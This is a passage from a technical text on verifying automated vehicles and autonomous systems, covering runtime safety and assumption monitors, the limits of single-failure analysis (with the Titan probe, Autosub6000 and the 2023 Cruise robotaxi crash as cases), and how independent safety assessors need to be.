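or 63 km/h. The calculation is easy, but the monitor needs current values for all the quantities in it:

| Quantity | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel sensors, compared with satellite positioning | Wheels slip on wet roads, and worn tyres change the reading |
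| Reaction time | Time stamps from camera image to brake pressure | The delay may grow when the computer is busy |
| Braking | Rain and temperature sensors, wheel slip in light braking | Only hard braking reveals the full braking strength |
| Sensing range | Distance at which the sensors first detect mapped road signs | A reflective sign is easier to detect than a person in a dark coat |

Small errors in the assumed braking strength or sensing range can make the calculated safe speed too high. If the true braking strength is 2.5 m/s² instead of 3, the safe speed falls from 17.5 to 16.1 m/s. If the true sensing range is 50 m instead of 60, it falls to 15.9 m/s. A cautious developer would use the lowest plausible values and have the monitor assume wet-road braking whenever its sensor readings were inconclusive.

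Slowing down also takes time. A vehicle driving at 20 m/s into sudden heavy spray needs about 1.3 s to react and slow to 17.5 m/s. If a stationary obstacle came into view at 60 m just as the spray began, the vehicle would hit it at 10 m/s. The monitor therefore has to respond to early signs of rain, before the sensing range falls to 60 m.

Lowering the speed is only one possible response to weaker braking. Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect the weaker braking but cannot by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to choose the response in advance and verify it separately.

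### Monitoring the assumptions

A constraint monitor checks whether the vehicle is still safe, for example whether it can stop within its sensing range. An assumption monitor checks whether the environment still matches the one assumed in the proof, for example whether the road is dry. The difference matters because a vehicle may drive too fast on a wet road for an hour without meeting an obstacle, and a monitor that only checks for imminent collisions will report nothing.

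*Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculăesei, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, illustrates this with a robot that shares three lanes with moving obstacles. The robot must be stationary whenever an obstacle is within its safety distance. Its designers assumed that no obstacle moves faster than 2 units per time step, but two of the obstacles can reach 3. In one run, the robot kept to its constraint anyway, and the constraint monitor reported nothing wrong. In another, a fast obstacle overtook a slower one and reached the safety distance while the robot was still moving. The constraint monitor reported the violation only when it happened. A monitor that checked the speed assumption would warn as soon as it measured any obstacle moving faster than 2 units per time step.

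Aniculăesei derives such monitors from the hazard analysis:

1. Analysts list combinations of circumstances, such as the slope of the road, the weather and the behaviour of nearby traffic. They look for combinations that create a hazard although no part of the system has failed.
2. For each hazard, they identify the assumption that no longer holds, and attach it to the safety requirement in the form "if this assumption holds, the system meets this requirement". This resembles the assume-guarantee rule.
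3. They translate the statement into logic and use a model checker to confirm it for a model of the system.
4. They turn the "if" part into a monitor.
5. They deliberately break the assumption in a controlled test to confirm that the monitor raises an alarm.

She tested the approach with a delivery robot in a Stuttgart hospital. The robot carried medical materials from a waiting room to a kitchen, while project staff played the parts of nurses and visitors. It ran each of nine test cases ten times. In one case, people kept to the assumed maximum speed, and the robot never violated its constraint. In the other eight, they moved up to 25% or 50% faster than assumed, and the robot violated the constraint in all but the one with the longest sensor range. In all three pairs of cases with the same sensor range, the smaller excess speed led to fewer violations.

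These results support monitoring the speed assumption, but the samples are small. Ten runs without a violation show only, at 95% confidence, that the true violation rate is below about 26%. The published comparison counts violations of the constraint but does not measure how much warning the assumption monitor gave or whether the robot could have used it.

Aniculăesei's other test used software that estimates a car's speed from its wheels and satellite positioning. The software's accuracy depended on assumptions about the slope of the road and the car's acceleration. During smooth driving, the monitors found no violation of these assumptions. On a more abrupt drive, the car violated the assumed limit on forward acceleration for roughly the first 230 seconds. The stated limit, 0.001 m/s², is far too low for ordinary driving and may be a mistake in the units, so the test is better evidence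 that the monitor can distinguish two driving styles than that the limit was right.

These monitors for the car compared assumed probabilities with observed frequencies. For instance, the requirement assumed a probability of at least 99% that the slope stayed below 12%, and the monitor compared this with the share of slope readings below 12%. Such a monitor tolerates brief sensor errors, but it can also miss a short, steep hill.

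Both sets of monitors only raised alarms, since Aniculăesei left the system's response to other work. She also acknowledges that a hazard analysis is never complete. A hazard that nobody thinks of, such as spray from lorries, will have no monitor.

### Ways in which monitoring fails

A monitor misses a violation if its threshold is too lenient, its measurements are wrong or it checks too seldom. A stricter threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly triggers the brakes once in a million checks, or once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would then make 360 needless emergency stops a day, any of which could cause a rear-end collision.

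The developer could require three alarms in a row before the vehicle brakes. This removes brief errors but delays braking by 0.2 s, or 4 m at 20 m/s. It does little about persistent errors, such as when the sensor reports a metal plate in the road as an obstacle in every reading. A milder first response can help more. If the monitor first slows the vehicle gently, a false alarm delays the trip by a few seconds, and the lower speed leaves more time for the next check if the alarm is real.

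The 2017 edition of F3269 warned that false alarms also undermine users' confidence in the system. A safety driver who has experienced twenty needless stops may have switched the monitor off by the time a stop is needed.

A more serious weakness arises when the monitor and the controller share a faulty sensor. If both use the same camera and mud covers the lens, the controller detects no obstacles and the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room to stop, so even a monitor with perfect code offers no protection. F3269 addresses part of the problem by having the input manager compare independent measurements. For example, if the wheels lock on ice, the wheel sensors report zero speed while satellite positioning still shows 15 m/s. The comparison reveals an error, but the input manager still needs a rule for choosing between the two values. For the stopping constraint, the higher speed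 is the safe choice.

Components can also be built on the same mistaken assumption. A team that forgot about floating logs when it designed a ship's navigation system would probably forget them again when it designed the monitor. Haugen argues in *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents* that if the developer of a ship's control system also builds the software that checks it, the same biases may affect both and hide critical defects. He therefore wants assessors to examine the checking software with a strictness that matches its role and the danger posed by the ship's system.

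The fallback may itself be unsafe. Full braking protects the person in front of the vehicle but endangers a motorcyclist close behind. Stopping in the lane is reasonable on a quiet street but less so in a tunnel or on a level crossing. In the 2023 Cruise collision, the vehicle dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Some developers therefore build fail-operational vehicles, which can keep driving after a fault until they reach a better place to stop. This makes the fallback more useful but also more complicated, and at some point it becomes as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

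### What an assessor must verify about the monitor

The assessor should treat the monitor, the switch and the fallback as one safety system and check at least the following:

- **The rule.** The monitor's formula matches the safety constraint, including its units, and the code implements it correctly.
- **The inputs.** Each measurement is accurate enough, and at least one source does not depend on the component under watch. If data are missing or old, the monitor assumes the worse case.
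- **The timing.** The threshold covers the longest delay from sensor to brakes, measured while the computer is under full load.
- **The fallback.** It succeeds from every state in which the monitor could trigger it, including the worst permitted weather, load and tyre wear.
- **The switch.** The complex controller cannot block or overrule it, and a crash of the main computer does not stop it from working.
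- **The return.** The vehicle does not hand control back while the danger remains, and it does not chatter.

The assessor can use proof to check the rule and much of the switching logic. The inputs and the fallback also need physical tests in which the assessor creates the conditions the monitor should detect. For the example vehicle, the assessor could wet the track, cover part of a sensor and place a dummy at the edge of the reduced sensing range. To measure false alarms, the assessor also needs many hours of ordinary driving that include encounters with harmless things that resemble danger, such as steam from a drain.

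After deployment, the operator should record every time the monitor intervenes. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated interventions in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. If a monitor brakes the vehicle every day, the braking may be preventing accidents, but it also indicates that the planner, the threshold or the operational design domain needs to change. A log without interventions is harder to interpret, because a monitor with a broken sensor would produce the same log. The operator therefore has to test the monitor regularly, for example by feeding it a simulated obstacle while the vehicle is parked.

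## Why check only one environmental failure at a time?

An environmental failure occurs when the surroundings differ from what the verification assumed, such as when a road is wet or a satellite signal is lost. Engineers make the single-failure assumption, which limits the analysis to cases with at most one failure, because the number of combinations grows too fast to check them all. However, a system that passes every single-failure check can still be unsafe when two failures occur together, and one event, such as heavy rain, often causes both.

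Checking one failure at a time can mean several different restrictions. In nuclear power, it usually means one broken component on top of the accident that the safety system has to handle. For designers of driving computers, it may mean one faulty part of the computer. In a study of a probe for Saturn's moon Titan, only one condition could change in any time step, although a second could change a moment later. Most published rules concern faults inside the machine, so an assessor who applies them to weather or traffic has to decide what counts as one failure. Rain could count as one, or as two if the assessor lists weaker braking and shorter sensing range separately.

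### What the restriction saves

Suppose an assessor lists 20 environmental failures, each either present or absent, and simulates every case for an hour:

| Failures present at once | Cases | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | Less than a day |
| Two | 190 | 8 days |
| Three | 1,140 | 7 weeks |
| Any number, including none | 1,048,576 | 120 years |

The last figure is 2²⁰, and each further failure on the list doubles it.

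A second reason for the restriction is that rare, independent failures seldom occur on the same trip. If each of the 20 failures affects one trip in 1,000, about one trip in 50 has at least one failure, and 99% of those trips have exactly one. Checking the 20 single cases therefore covers nearly all the trips on which anything goes wrong, as long as the failures really are independent.

The order of failures can matter as well. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, checked the logic that switches an automated car between its normal mode and three fallback modes. They modelled 42 failures of control units, communication links and power supplies. The correct fallback after two failures depended on which came first, so they ran 42 single cases and 42 × 42 ordered pairs, 1,806 in all. This took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.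 At the same speed, ordered triples would take about 51 days.

The first attempts to check even these pairs ran out of memory or ran for hours without finishing, so the team limited the check to 70 steps of 10 milliseconds each. The result covers only 0.7 seconds of operation, and it could miss two failures that interact more slowly. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a similar problem with satellites. The researchers could analyse a thruster failure, but adding the conditions for further thrusters made the model too large to build in a reasonable time.

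### The rule in nuclear, aviation and automotive safety

United States nuclear rules require a safety system to work after an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, even if one of its own components fails. Several failures that result from a single occurrence count as one. Some failures are hidden because no test or alarm would reveal them. Analysts have to assume that all the hidden failures they can identify have already happened, then add the single failure.

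Common causes of failure need separate treatment, because a rule about one component failing offers little protection against an event that disables all the spares. Designers guard against earthquakes and floods with specific design requirements, and against shared software errors with quality control and differently designed backup systems. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the backup diesel generators, so having more than one generator helped little.

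Aviation rules for large aircraft forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. (The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function that a single faulty sensor could trigger.) The rules also limit catastrophes to about one in a billion flight hours. This limit covers combinations of failures, so designers calculate how likely those combinations are.

A hidden failure can leave an aircraft one failure away from a catastrophe. European rules have restricted designs that allow this since 2020, and American rules have since 2024. The manufacturer has to show that more redundancy would be impractical, that the second failure is unlikely, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. To find common causes of failure, analysts examine each zone of the aircraft for parts that one event could damage together. They also study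 dangers such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, and look for design or maintenance errors that could affect supposedly independent parts.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 distinguishes faults that can cause harm alone from those that can do so only in combination with a second fault. Engineers usually disregard combinations of three or more faults unless their safety concept shows that these matter. The standard sets separate targets for limiting "latent" faults, which neither the vehicle's diagnostics nor the driver detects in time. It also requires an analysis of dependent failures, in which one event disables two parts or one failure causes another.

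A wet road falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262 because it is not a malfunction. A developer could therefore complete the ISO 26262 analysis of double faults without considering rain and a reduced sensing range together.

### Titan: one change per time step

Braman's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems* (2009), shows how an analysis comes to depend on such a restriction. It examines control programs that give a robot goals and several tactics for reaching each one. If a sensor fails or the weather changes, the program switches tactics. To verify such a program, Braman's software converted it into a set of modes, with a "failure transition" wherever a change in conditions would force a switch.

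The number of these transitions grows quickly with the number of conditions that can fail. If nine conditions can each fail in a given mode, there are nine single failures but 511 combinations of one or more failures. Braman therefore gave the software an option to build only the single-failure transitions. She wrote that this could be justified if the model can pass through several modes without any time elapsing, because a double failure then becomes two single failures in a row. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that multiple failures do not cause an unsafe condition. With PHAVer, the model checker she used, only this assumption was available. It comes close to assuming what the check is meant to show, so an assessor would want separate evidence for it.

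Her largest example was a proposed lighter-than-air probe, or "aerobot", that would explore Titan without waiting for instructions from Earth. Its power had to stay above 10%. It also had to stay high enough to clear the terrain whenever it could not see the ground well and was unsure of its position. Nine conditions affected its choice of tactics, including wind, sunlight, camera health and remaining power.

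The software could convert this program only under the assumption that at most one of the nine conditions changes in any time step. Two conditions could still be bad together if they had changed in different steps. The assumption excluded events such as a thick cloud hiding the ground and dimming the sun at the same moment. Even with this assumption, the conversion took nearly five hours and produced 544 modes. The nine conditions have 4,608 possible combinations of values, so the complete model had more than 2.5 million states, and PHAVer could not verify it.

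Braman then changed the design rules so that only the current conditions determine the tactic. A new program could search the modes directly, without building the transitions between them, so it no longer needed the limit on simultaneous changes. It finished in about 17 minutes and found that the probe's power could fall below 10% if power was already under 30%, the wind was strong and sunlight was weak. She added a tactic in which the probe floats at its highest permitted altitude when power and sunlight are both low.

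This flaw appears only when strong wind and weak sunlight occur together, so an analysis limited to one bad condition per mission would have missed it. Assuming one change per step would have allowed that combination, because the wind could rise in one step and the light could fade in the next. The phrase "single failure" alone doesn't show which restriction applied.

The proof also assumed that the probe knows the true state of each condition. Braman and Murray, in *Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty*, call this unrealistic for autonomous systems. They describe how to calculate the probability that a verified program becomes unsafe because its estimates are wrong. In the Titan example, the estimates were right between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on the condition, and the probability of violating the altitude constraint was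 about 0.9% per time step, with an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points. A hidden failure is in effect two failures, the original one and the system's failure to detect it.

### Autosub6000: faults that the checker can switch on

Some models allow many failures at once. Autosub6000 is an unmanned submarine that surveys the deep ocean and has travelled 30 km under an Antarctic ice shelf, where its ship could neither contact nor rescue it. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues combined model checking with fault injection, in which engineers add faulty behaviour to a model of a working system.

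The method works as follows:

1. Engineers describe the submarine's control logic in ordinary engineering software, and a compiler converts it into 27 communicating components.
2. They choose faults and adverse conditions from real missions. The 13 in this study included low battery power, an obstacle ahead and an avoidance manoeuvre that goes on for too long.
3. A second program adds a switch for each one. A switch may stay off throughout a run or turn on, for instance at a random time.
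4. The model checker examines the possible runs and tests whether the required properties hold.

Ezekiel and colleagues do not state a limit of one fault at a time. If the 13 switches are independent, they allow 8,192 combinations. Some properties combine two conditions, such as reaching the minimum clearance below the ice and the minimum height above the seabed. The model had about 47 billion reachable states, but the checker handles states in large sets, and it confirmed all 85 properties in just under two hours.

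One property was that if power is low and the submarine does not look faulty to the crew, it eventually enters a particular mission-ending state. Another was that in that state, the submarine's mission software can determine that at least one of five problems has occurred, but not which one. This is enough to end the mission, though perhaps not to choose a repair.

The check was feasible partly because the model was entirely discrete, with conditions such as "power low" instead of a continuously changing battery level. PHAVer, by contrast, had to track continuous quantities on Titan. Because of this simplification, the Autosub result covers the mission logic but not, for example, whether the sonar detects thin ice. It also covers only the faults the engineers listed, although it removes much of the need to guess which of them might occur together.

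### A driving computer with at most one faulty part

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević state their restriction unusually clearly in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. Their driving computer has a "commander" that plans the vehicle's path and a monitor that calculates the free space around the vehicle. A separate checker passes the path to the steering and brakes only if it lies entirely within that space.

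The monitor may reject a safe path because it measures obstacles less precisely than the commander. To prevent these false alarms, the monitor sends its map of free space to the commander, which plans only within the area that both maps show as free. A faulty monitor can shrink this area but not enlarge it, so the exchange should not lead a working commander into danger.

The proof assumes that the commander, the monitor's map and the checker fail independently, with at most one failing. Its main condition can be written as

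not (commander faulty and monitor faulty)

Mehmed and colleagues also assume that a broken checker sends no path at all, in which case a backup system takes over. Under these conditions, they proved that the commander's path is never rejected when both the commander and the monitor are working. An expert needed less than a month to build the model, and an ordinary laptop checked it in seconds.

The single-failure assumption excludes the case in which the commander and the monitor are both wrong, which is when the vehicle most needs its monitor. If the commander plans a path through a pedestrian and the monitor shows that space as free, the checker lets the path through. Mehmed and colleagues leave such missed dangers to other measures, such as using different designs for the commander and the monitor. Under the assumption, a danger the monitor misses does no harm, because the commander must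 also be wrong before anyone is hurt. But low sun or spray can affect both sets of sensors, and then their failures are not independent.

### Two conditions that are safe separately

The example vehicle passes two single-failure checks and fails when the conditions coincide. At 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s, the stopping formula gives these results:

| Conditions | Distance needed | Distance seen | Result |
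|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear sensors | 43.3 m | 100 m | Passes |
| Wet road only | 76.7 m | 100 m | Passes |
| Reduced sensing only | 43.3 m | 60 m | Passes |
| Wet road and reduced sensing | 76.7 m | 60 m | Fails by 16.7 m |

Each failure uses up part of a margin that the assessor assumed was fully available when checking the other. Checking the failures separately misses this interaction, even though each check is correct.

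How often the combination occurs depends on whether one condition makes the other more likely. The probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose wet roads and poor visibility each affect one trip in 1,000. If they are independent, they coincide on one trip in a million. If they are linked, so that one in ten trips on wet roads also has poor visibility, they coincide on one trip in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would meet the combination about once every 100 days in the first case and about once a day in the second. Separate counts of wet roads and poor visibility would not reveal this difference, because each condition is equally frequent in both cases.

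Even when failures are independent, pairs of them occur on more than one trip in a million, because there are many possible pairs. With 20 independent failures, each affecting one trip in 1,000, two or more occur together on about one trip in 5,300. An assessor who dismisses each of the 190 possible pairs as too rare may therefore miss that their combined rate is high enough to matter.

Braman's thesis mentions a real double failure in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Caltech's entry had a failed laser sensor and a degraded satellite position, lost track of where it was, and swerved off the road into concrete barriers. According to Braman, the control system did not account for the health of these sensors.

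### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in that lane hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from the investigations that Cruise commissioned:

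| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The predicted paths of the woman and the other car suggest a possible collision, but the robotaxi's software does not consider one |
| −2.9 s | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 s | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead. Braking now would avoid contact |
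| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the vehicle |
| 8.8 s | It stops, having dragged her about 6 m |

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the vehicle pulled over because it had misclassified the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors, about the woman's location, the part of the vehicle that hit her and the vehicle's position. But Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so an analysis that counted only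 broken components would have found no failures.

Most of the sequence resulted from the first collision, which put the woman close to the front of the robotaxi, where the bodywork partly blocked the laser sensors' view. The poor view contributed to the wrong classification, which contributed to the decision to pull over. Treating three of these steps as independent, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would have given a combined probability of 1 in 1 billion. But the first collision made the later steps far more likely. The error about the vehicle's own position may have been a separate failure.

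The nuclear rule counts all failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, so a single-failure analysis could have included most of this sequence. Analysts would have needed to ask what happens after a nearby car hits a pedestrian, and to follow the consequences past the robotaxi's first stop. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the vehicle to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical". He replies that crashes caused by others are to be expected, and that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to the vast majority of them.

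Cruise's first remedy was narrow. In November 2023 it recalled software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, because the vehicles might pull over after a collision when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Koopman wanted broader changes, including a rule that a remote operator must approve any movement after such a collision. The law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator deals mainly with what the company disclosed and leaves the question of vehicle safety to engineers.

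### Testing combinations

In pairwise testing, every pair of conditions appears together in at least one test, but one test can cover several pairs. Four runs are enough for three yes-or-no conditions:

| Run | Road | Sensors | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Clean | Day |
| 2 | Dry | Dirty | Night |
| 3 | Wet | Clean | Night |
| 4 | Wet | Dirty | Day |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations of their values. Run 4 would reveal the stopping problem if the dirt reduced the sensing range to 60 m. No run combines a wet road, dirty sensors and darkness, so these runs would miss a failure that needs all three. Three-way testing would catch it, which here requires all eight combinations.

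The savings increase with the number of conditions. Eight well-chosen runs cover every pair among 20 conditions. Studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in the early 2000s found that one or two conditions triggered most of the software failures they examined, and that none needed more than six. This supports testing small combinations first, but the studies covered programs such as web browsers and medical-device software, not vehicles in bad weather.

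Environmental failures are also awkward to combine in this way. Most of the eight runs would combine about ten failures. If one of them stops the vehicle from moving, the run provides no evidence about the other pairs. An assessor may do better to run the 190 pairs separately in simulation and use the track for those with the smallest margins. The tests should also vary the severity and order of the failures. Ice that cut the example vehicle's braking to 1 m/s² would raise its stopping distance to 210 m, so that failure alone would be enough to cause a collision.

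### Looking for common causes

An assessor can also start with events in the world and list every assumption that each could violate. For the example vehicle, part of the list might be:

| Event | Braking | Sensing range | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Weaker | Shorter | Wheel slip distorts the measured speed |
| Snow | Much weaker | Shorter | Lane markings disappear |
| Mud from a lorry | Possibly weaker | Shorter | Several sensors may fail together |
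| Power fault in the vehicle | Possibly weaker | Possibly none | The monitor may stop as well |

The assessor then treats each row as one failure, with all its effects. Heavy rain becomes a single case, and the example vehicle fails it. This approach keeps most of the savings of a single-failure analysis and covers the combinations most likely to occur. Data from the road can help complete the table. If hard braking on wet roads often coincides with late detections, the assessor should not multiply their separate probabilities.

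The method depends on people thinking of the right events, and it doesn't cover failures that coincide by chance. Pairwise tests complement it because they can find some of these failures without anyone guessing the cause.

### Starting from unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses analysts want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, rather than with a list of failures. Analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for situations that could lead a controller to act in one of these unsafe ways.

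The Cruise vehicle's software could command it to pull over after a collision, which is unsafe if someone is under the vehicle. The analysts would next ask why the software might give that command anyway. It might, for example, have misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. They could reach this scenario without deciding how many things had failed or whether anything was broken. They might then require the vehicle to stay still until a person had checked the scene.

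STPA can also supply properties for a formal check. Fritzsch and colleagues describe earlier work that used STPA to derive logical requirements for an adaptive cruise control and then tested them with a model checker. But STPA gives no probabilities and has no natural stopping point. Two teams may produce different scenarios, and neither can show that its list is complete. An assessor could use STPA to find dangerous combinations, then use simulation or proof to determine whether the system handles them.

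### Proofs that tolerate a fixed number of failures

A stronger proof would show that the safety constraint holds as long as no more than k of the listed assumptions are false. Setting k = 1 gives the single-failure assumption. With k = 2 and 20 possible failures, the proof covers 211 cases, including the case with no failures. Fritzsch and colleagues' check of the switching logic comes close to proving this for two failures, within its 0.7-second limit.

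The proof must also limit how badly each assumption can fail. Suppose braking never falls below 3 m/s² and the sensing range never falls below 60 m. At 20 m/s, the example vehicle tolerates either failure alone but not both together. At 17.5 m/s, the monitor's speed limit for rain, it tolerates both. The stronger guarantee therefore requires the vehicle to drive one-eighth slower in all weather, unless the proof can rely on the monitor to apply the lower limit only when it rains.

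*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) adapts a related guarantee from research on multiprocessor computers. A system is κ-diagnosable if its tests always identify the faulty parts correctly when there are no more than κ of them. Suppose a vehicle measures the distance to an obstacle with a laser, a radar and a camera, and compares each pair of measurements. If only the camera is wrong, both comparisons involving it fail and the third succeeds, which identifies the camera as faulty. If spray makes the laser and the camera wrong in the same way, those two agree and the radar appears to be at fault. This system can diagnose one fault but not two, and a vehicle relying on it might discard its only correct measurement.

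Such guarantees are useful because their limit is explicit, but they do not show that the limit is high enough. That depends on how often more than k assumptions fail together, and the assessor needs evidence about common causes of failure to estimate this.

### How to state the restriction

A verification report should state the following wherever it gives its main result:

- the failures it considered, and how severe each could be;
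- how many could be present at once, and whether the limit applies to a whole journey, a single moment or changes within one time step;
- whether an event and its consequences count as one failure or several;
- whether the order of failures mattered, and whether some could already be present but hidden;
- the evidence that the failures are independent, and the known events that could cause several together;
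- the estimated probability of the excluded combinations, and what the system does if one occurs.

For the example vehicle, the statement could be short: "At speeds up to 20 m/s, the vehicle can stop within its sensing range if braking falls to 3 m/s² or the sensing range falls to 60 m, but not if both happen. Heavy rain can cause both. The vehicle must therefore slow to 17.5 m/s before rain reduces its sensing range to 60 m. We have not verified that its rain sensor gives enough warning for this."

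## How independent must an assessor be?

The developer of the example vehicle might prefer a report that doesn't mention heavy rain. An assessor from outside the design team will mention it only if they notice the problem, are free to report it and have the money to finish investigating it. These conditions correspond roughly to the technical, managerial and financial independence defined in the IEEE 1012 standard.

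### The three kinds of independence

Technical independence means that the assessor's staff did not help to develop the system and work out for themselves what problem it should solve. IEEE (2005) recommends this in the 2004 edition of the standard as a way to find subtle errors that people close to the design overlook. The assessor should also use its own test and analysis tools. It may share a simulator with the developers if a duplicate would cost too much, but should first check the simulator for errors that could hide errors in the software.

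Managerial independence means that the assessor belongs to a separate organisation from the programme's developers and managers. The assessor chooses what to examine, how and when, and sends its findings to both groups at the same time, without asking the developers for approval. This prevents a developer from steering the assessor away from a weak component or holding back an awkward report. The state of Georgia's *Independent verification and validation (IV&V) guidelines for statement of work (SOW) content* gives the assessor the same freedom to report to state and federal managers.

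Financial independence means that the developer does not control the assessor's budget. Otherwise, a developer who is behind schedule could pay for extra programmers by cancelling the assessor's last month of tests.

An assessor can have one kind of independence without the others. A university laboratory may have its own experts and tools, but if the developer chooses which roads it tests on, it lacks managerial independence. A company's safety department may report directly to the board and have a protected budget, but still depend on the design team's simulator. The shuttle's independent contractor was a separate company, yet the shuttle office could plan to end its contract.

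IEEE describes five common arrangements:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
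| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form for software whose errors could kill people, which would include the example vehicle's braking software. NASA's rule is stricter than the table. It does not allow the assessor to belong to any company associated with the developer, and it forbids perceived as well as actual conflicts of interest.

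### Graded requirements in four standards

Most safety standards require more independence as the possible harm increases. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. ISO 26262 grades road-vehicle functions from A to D, with D the most demanding. In DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, level A is the most demanding and covers software that could contribute to a catastrophe. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, has no such scale.

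| Standard | Where little harm is likely | Where the most harm is possible |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Level 1: an independent person | Level 4: an independent organisation |
| ISO 26262, safety assessment | A: no requirement. B: recommended, by a different person | D: someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |
| DO-178C | Level D: 2 of 26 objectives need independence | Level A: 30 of 71 objectives need independence |
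| UL 4600 | An independent assessor for every safety case | The same |

None of the four always requires an outside company. Under DO-178C, independence in verification means someone other than an item's author checks it, and a suitable tool can replace that person. The aviation authority then does its own review. UL 4600 permits an assessor from inside the company who is sufficiently independent of the development team. Under IEC 61508, a large company can use its own staff even for level 4, if they belong to an organisation with separate management and resources.

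At levels 2 and 3, IEC 61508 allows either of two degrees of independence, and the stricter one is more appropriate if the design is new or complex or the developer has little experience with similar systems. A learned pedestrian detector would usually meet at least one of these conditions. ISO 26262 requires its highest degree of independence for the review of the hazard analysis, whatever the grade of the function. The grade comes from that analysis, so if the review depended on the grade, a team that overlooked a hazard could give the function a low grade and avoid the review that might have found the hazard.

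These grades mostly concern who does the work and whom they report to. They offer less protection against two separate groups making the same mistake.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method assumes that the teams will make independent mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked from the same requirements, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

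*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported tests of separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

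The effect on voting was larger still. If three programs each fail independently on 0.07% of inputs, at least two of them fail together on about

3 × 0.0007² = 0.0000015

or 1.5 inputs in a million. In the experiment, groups of three failed on about 40 in a million. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on about 700 in a million, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system more than 20 times as reliable as the real one.

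The students had not copied from each other. Some lived 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and every set of correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Many of the faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but they caused joint failures because the same inputs exposed them.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each programmer gets a random tenth of these wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together on one input in a million. In fact they fail together on

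0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 100 in a million. The programmers never communicate, but the same inputs are difficult for both. An assessor may likewise overlook the same hazards as the developer simply because they are hard to think of.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They objected that it was a small class project with inadequate testing and no strict development method, and that better methods would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Only two of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance were identical.

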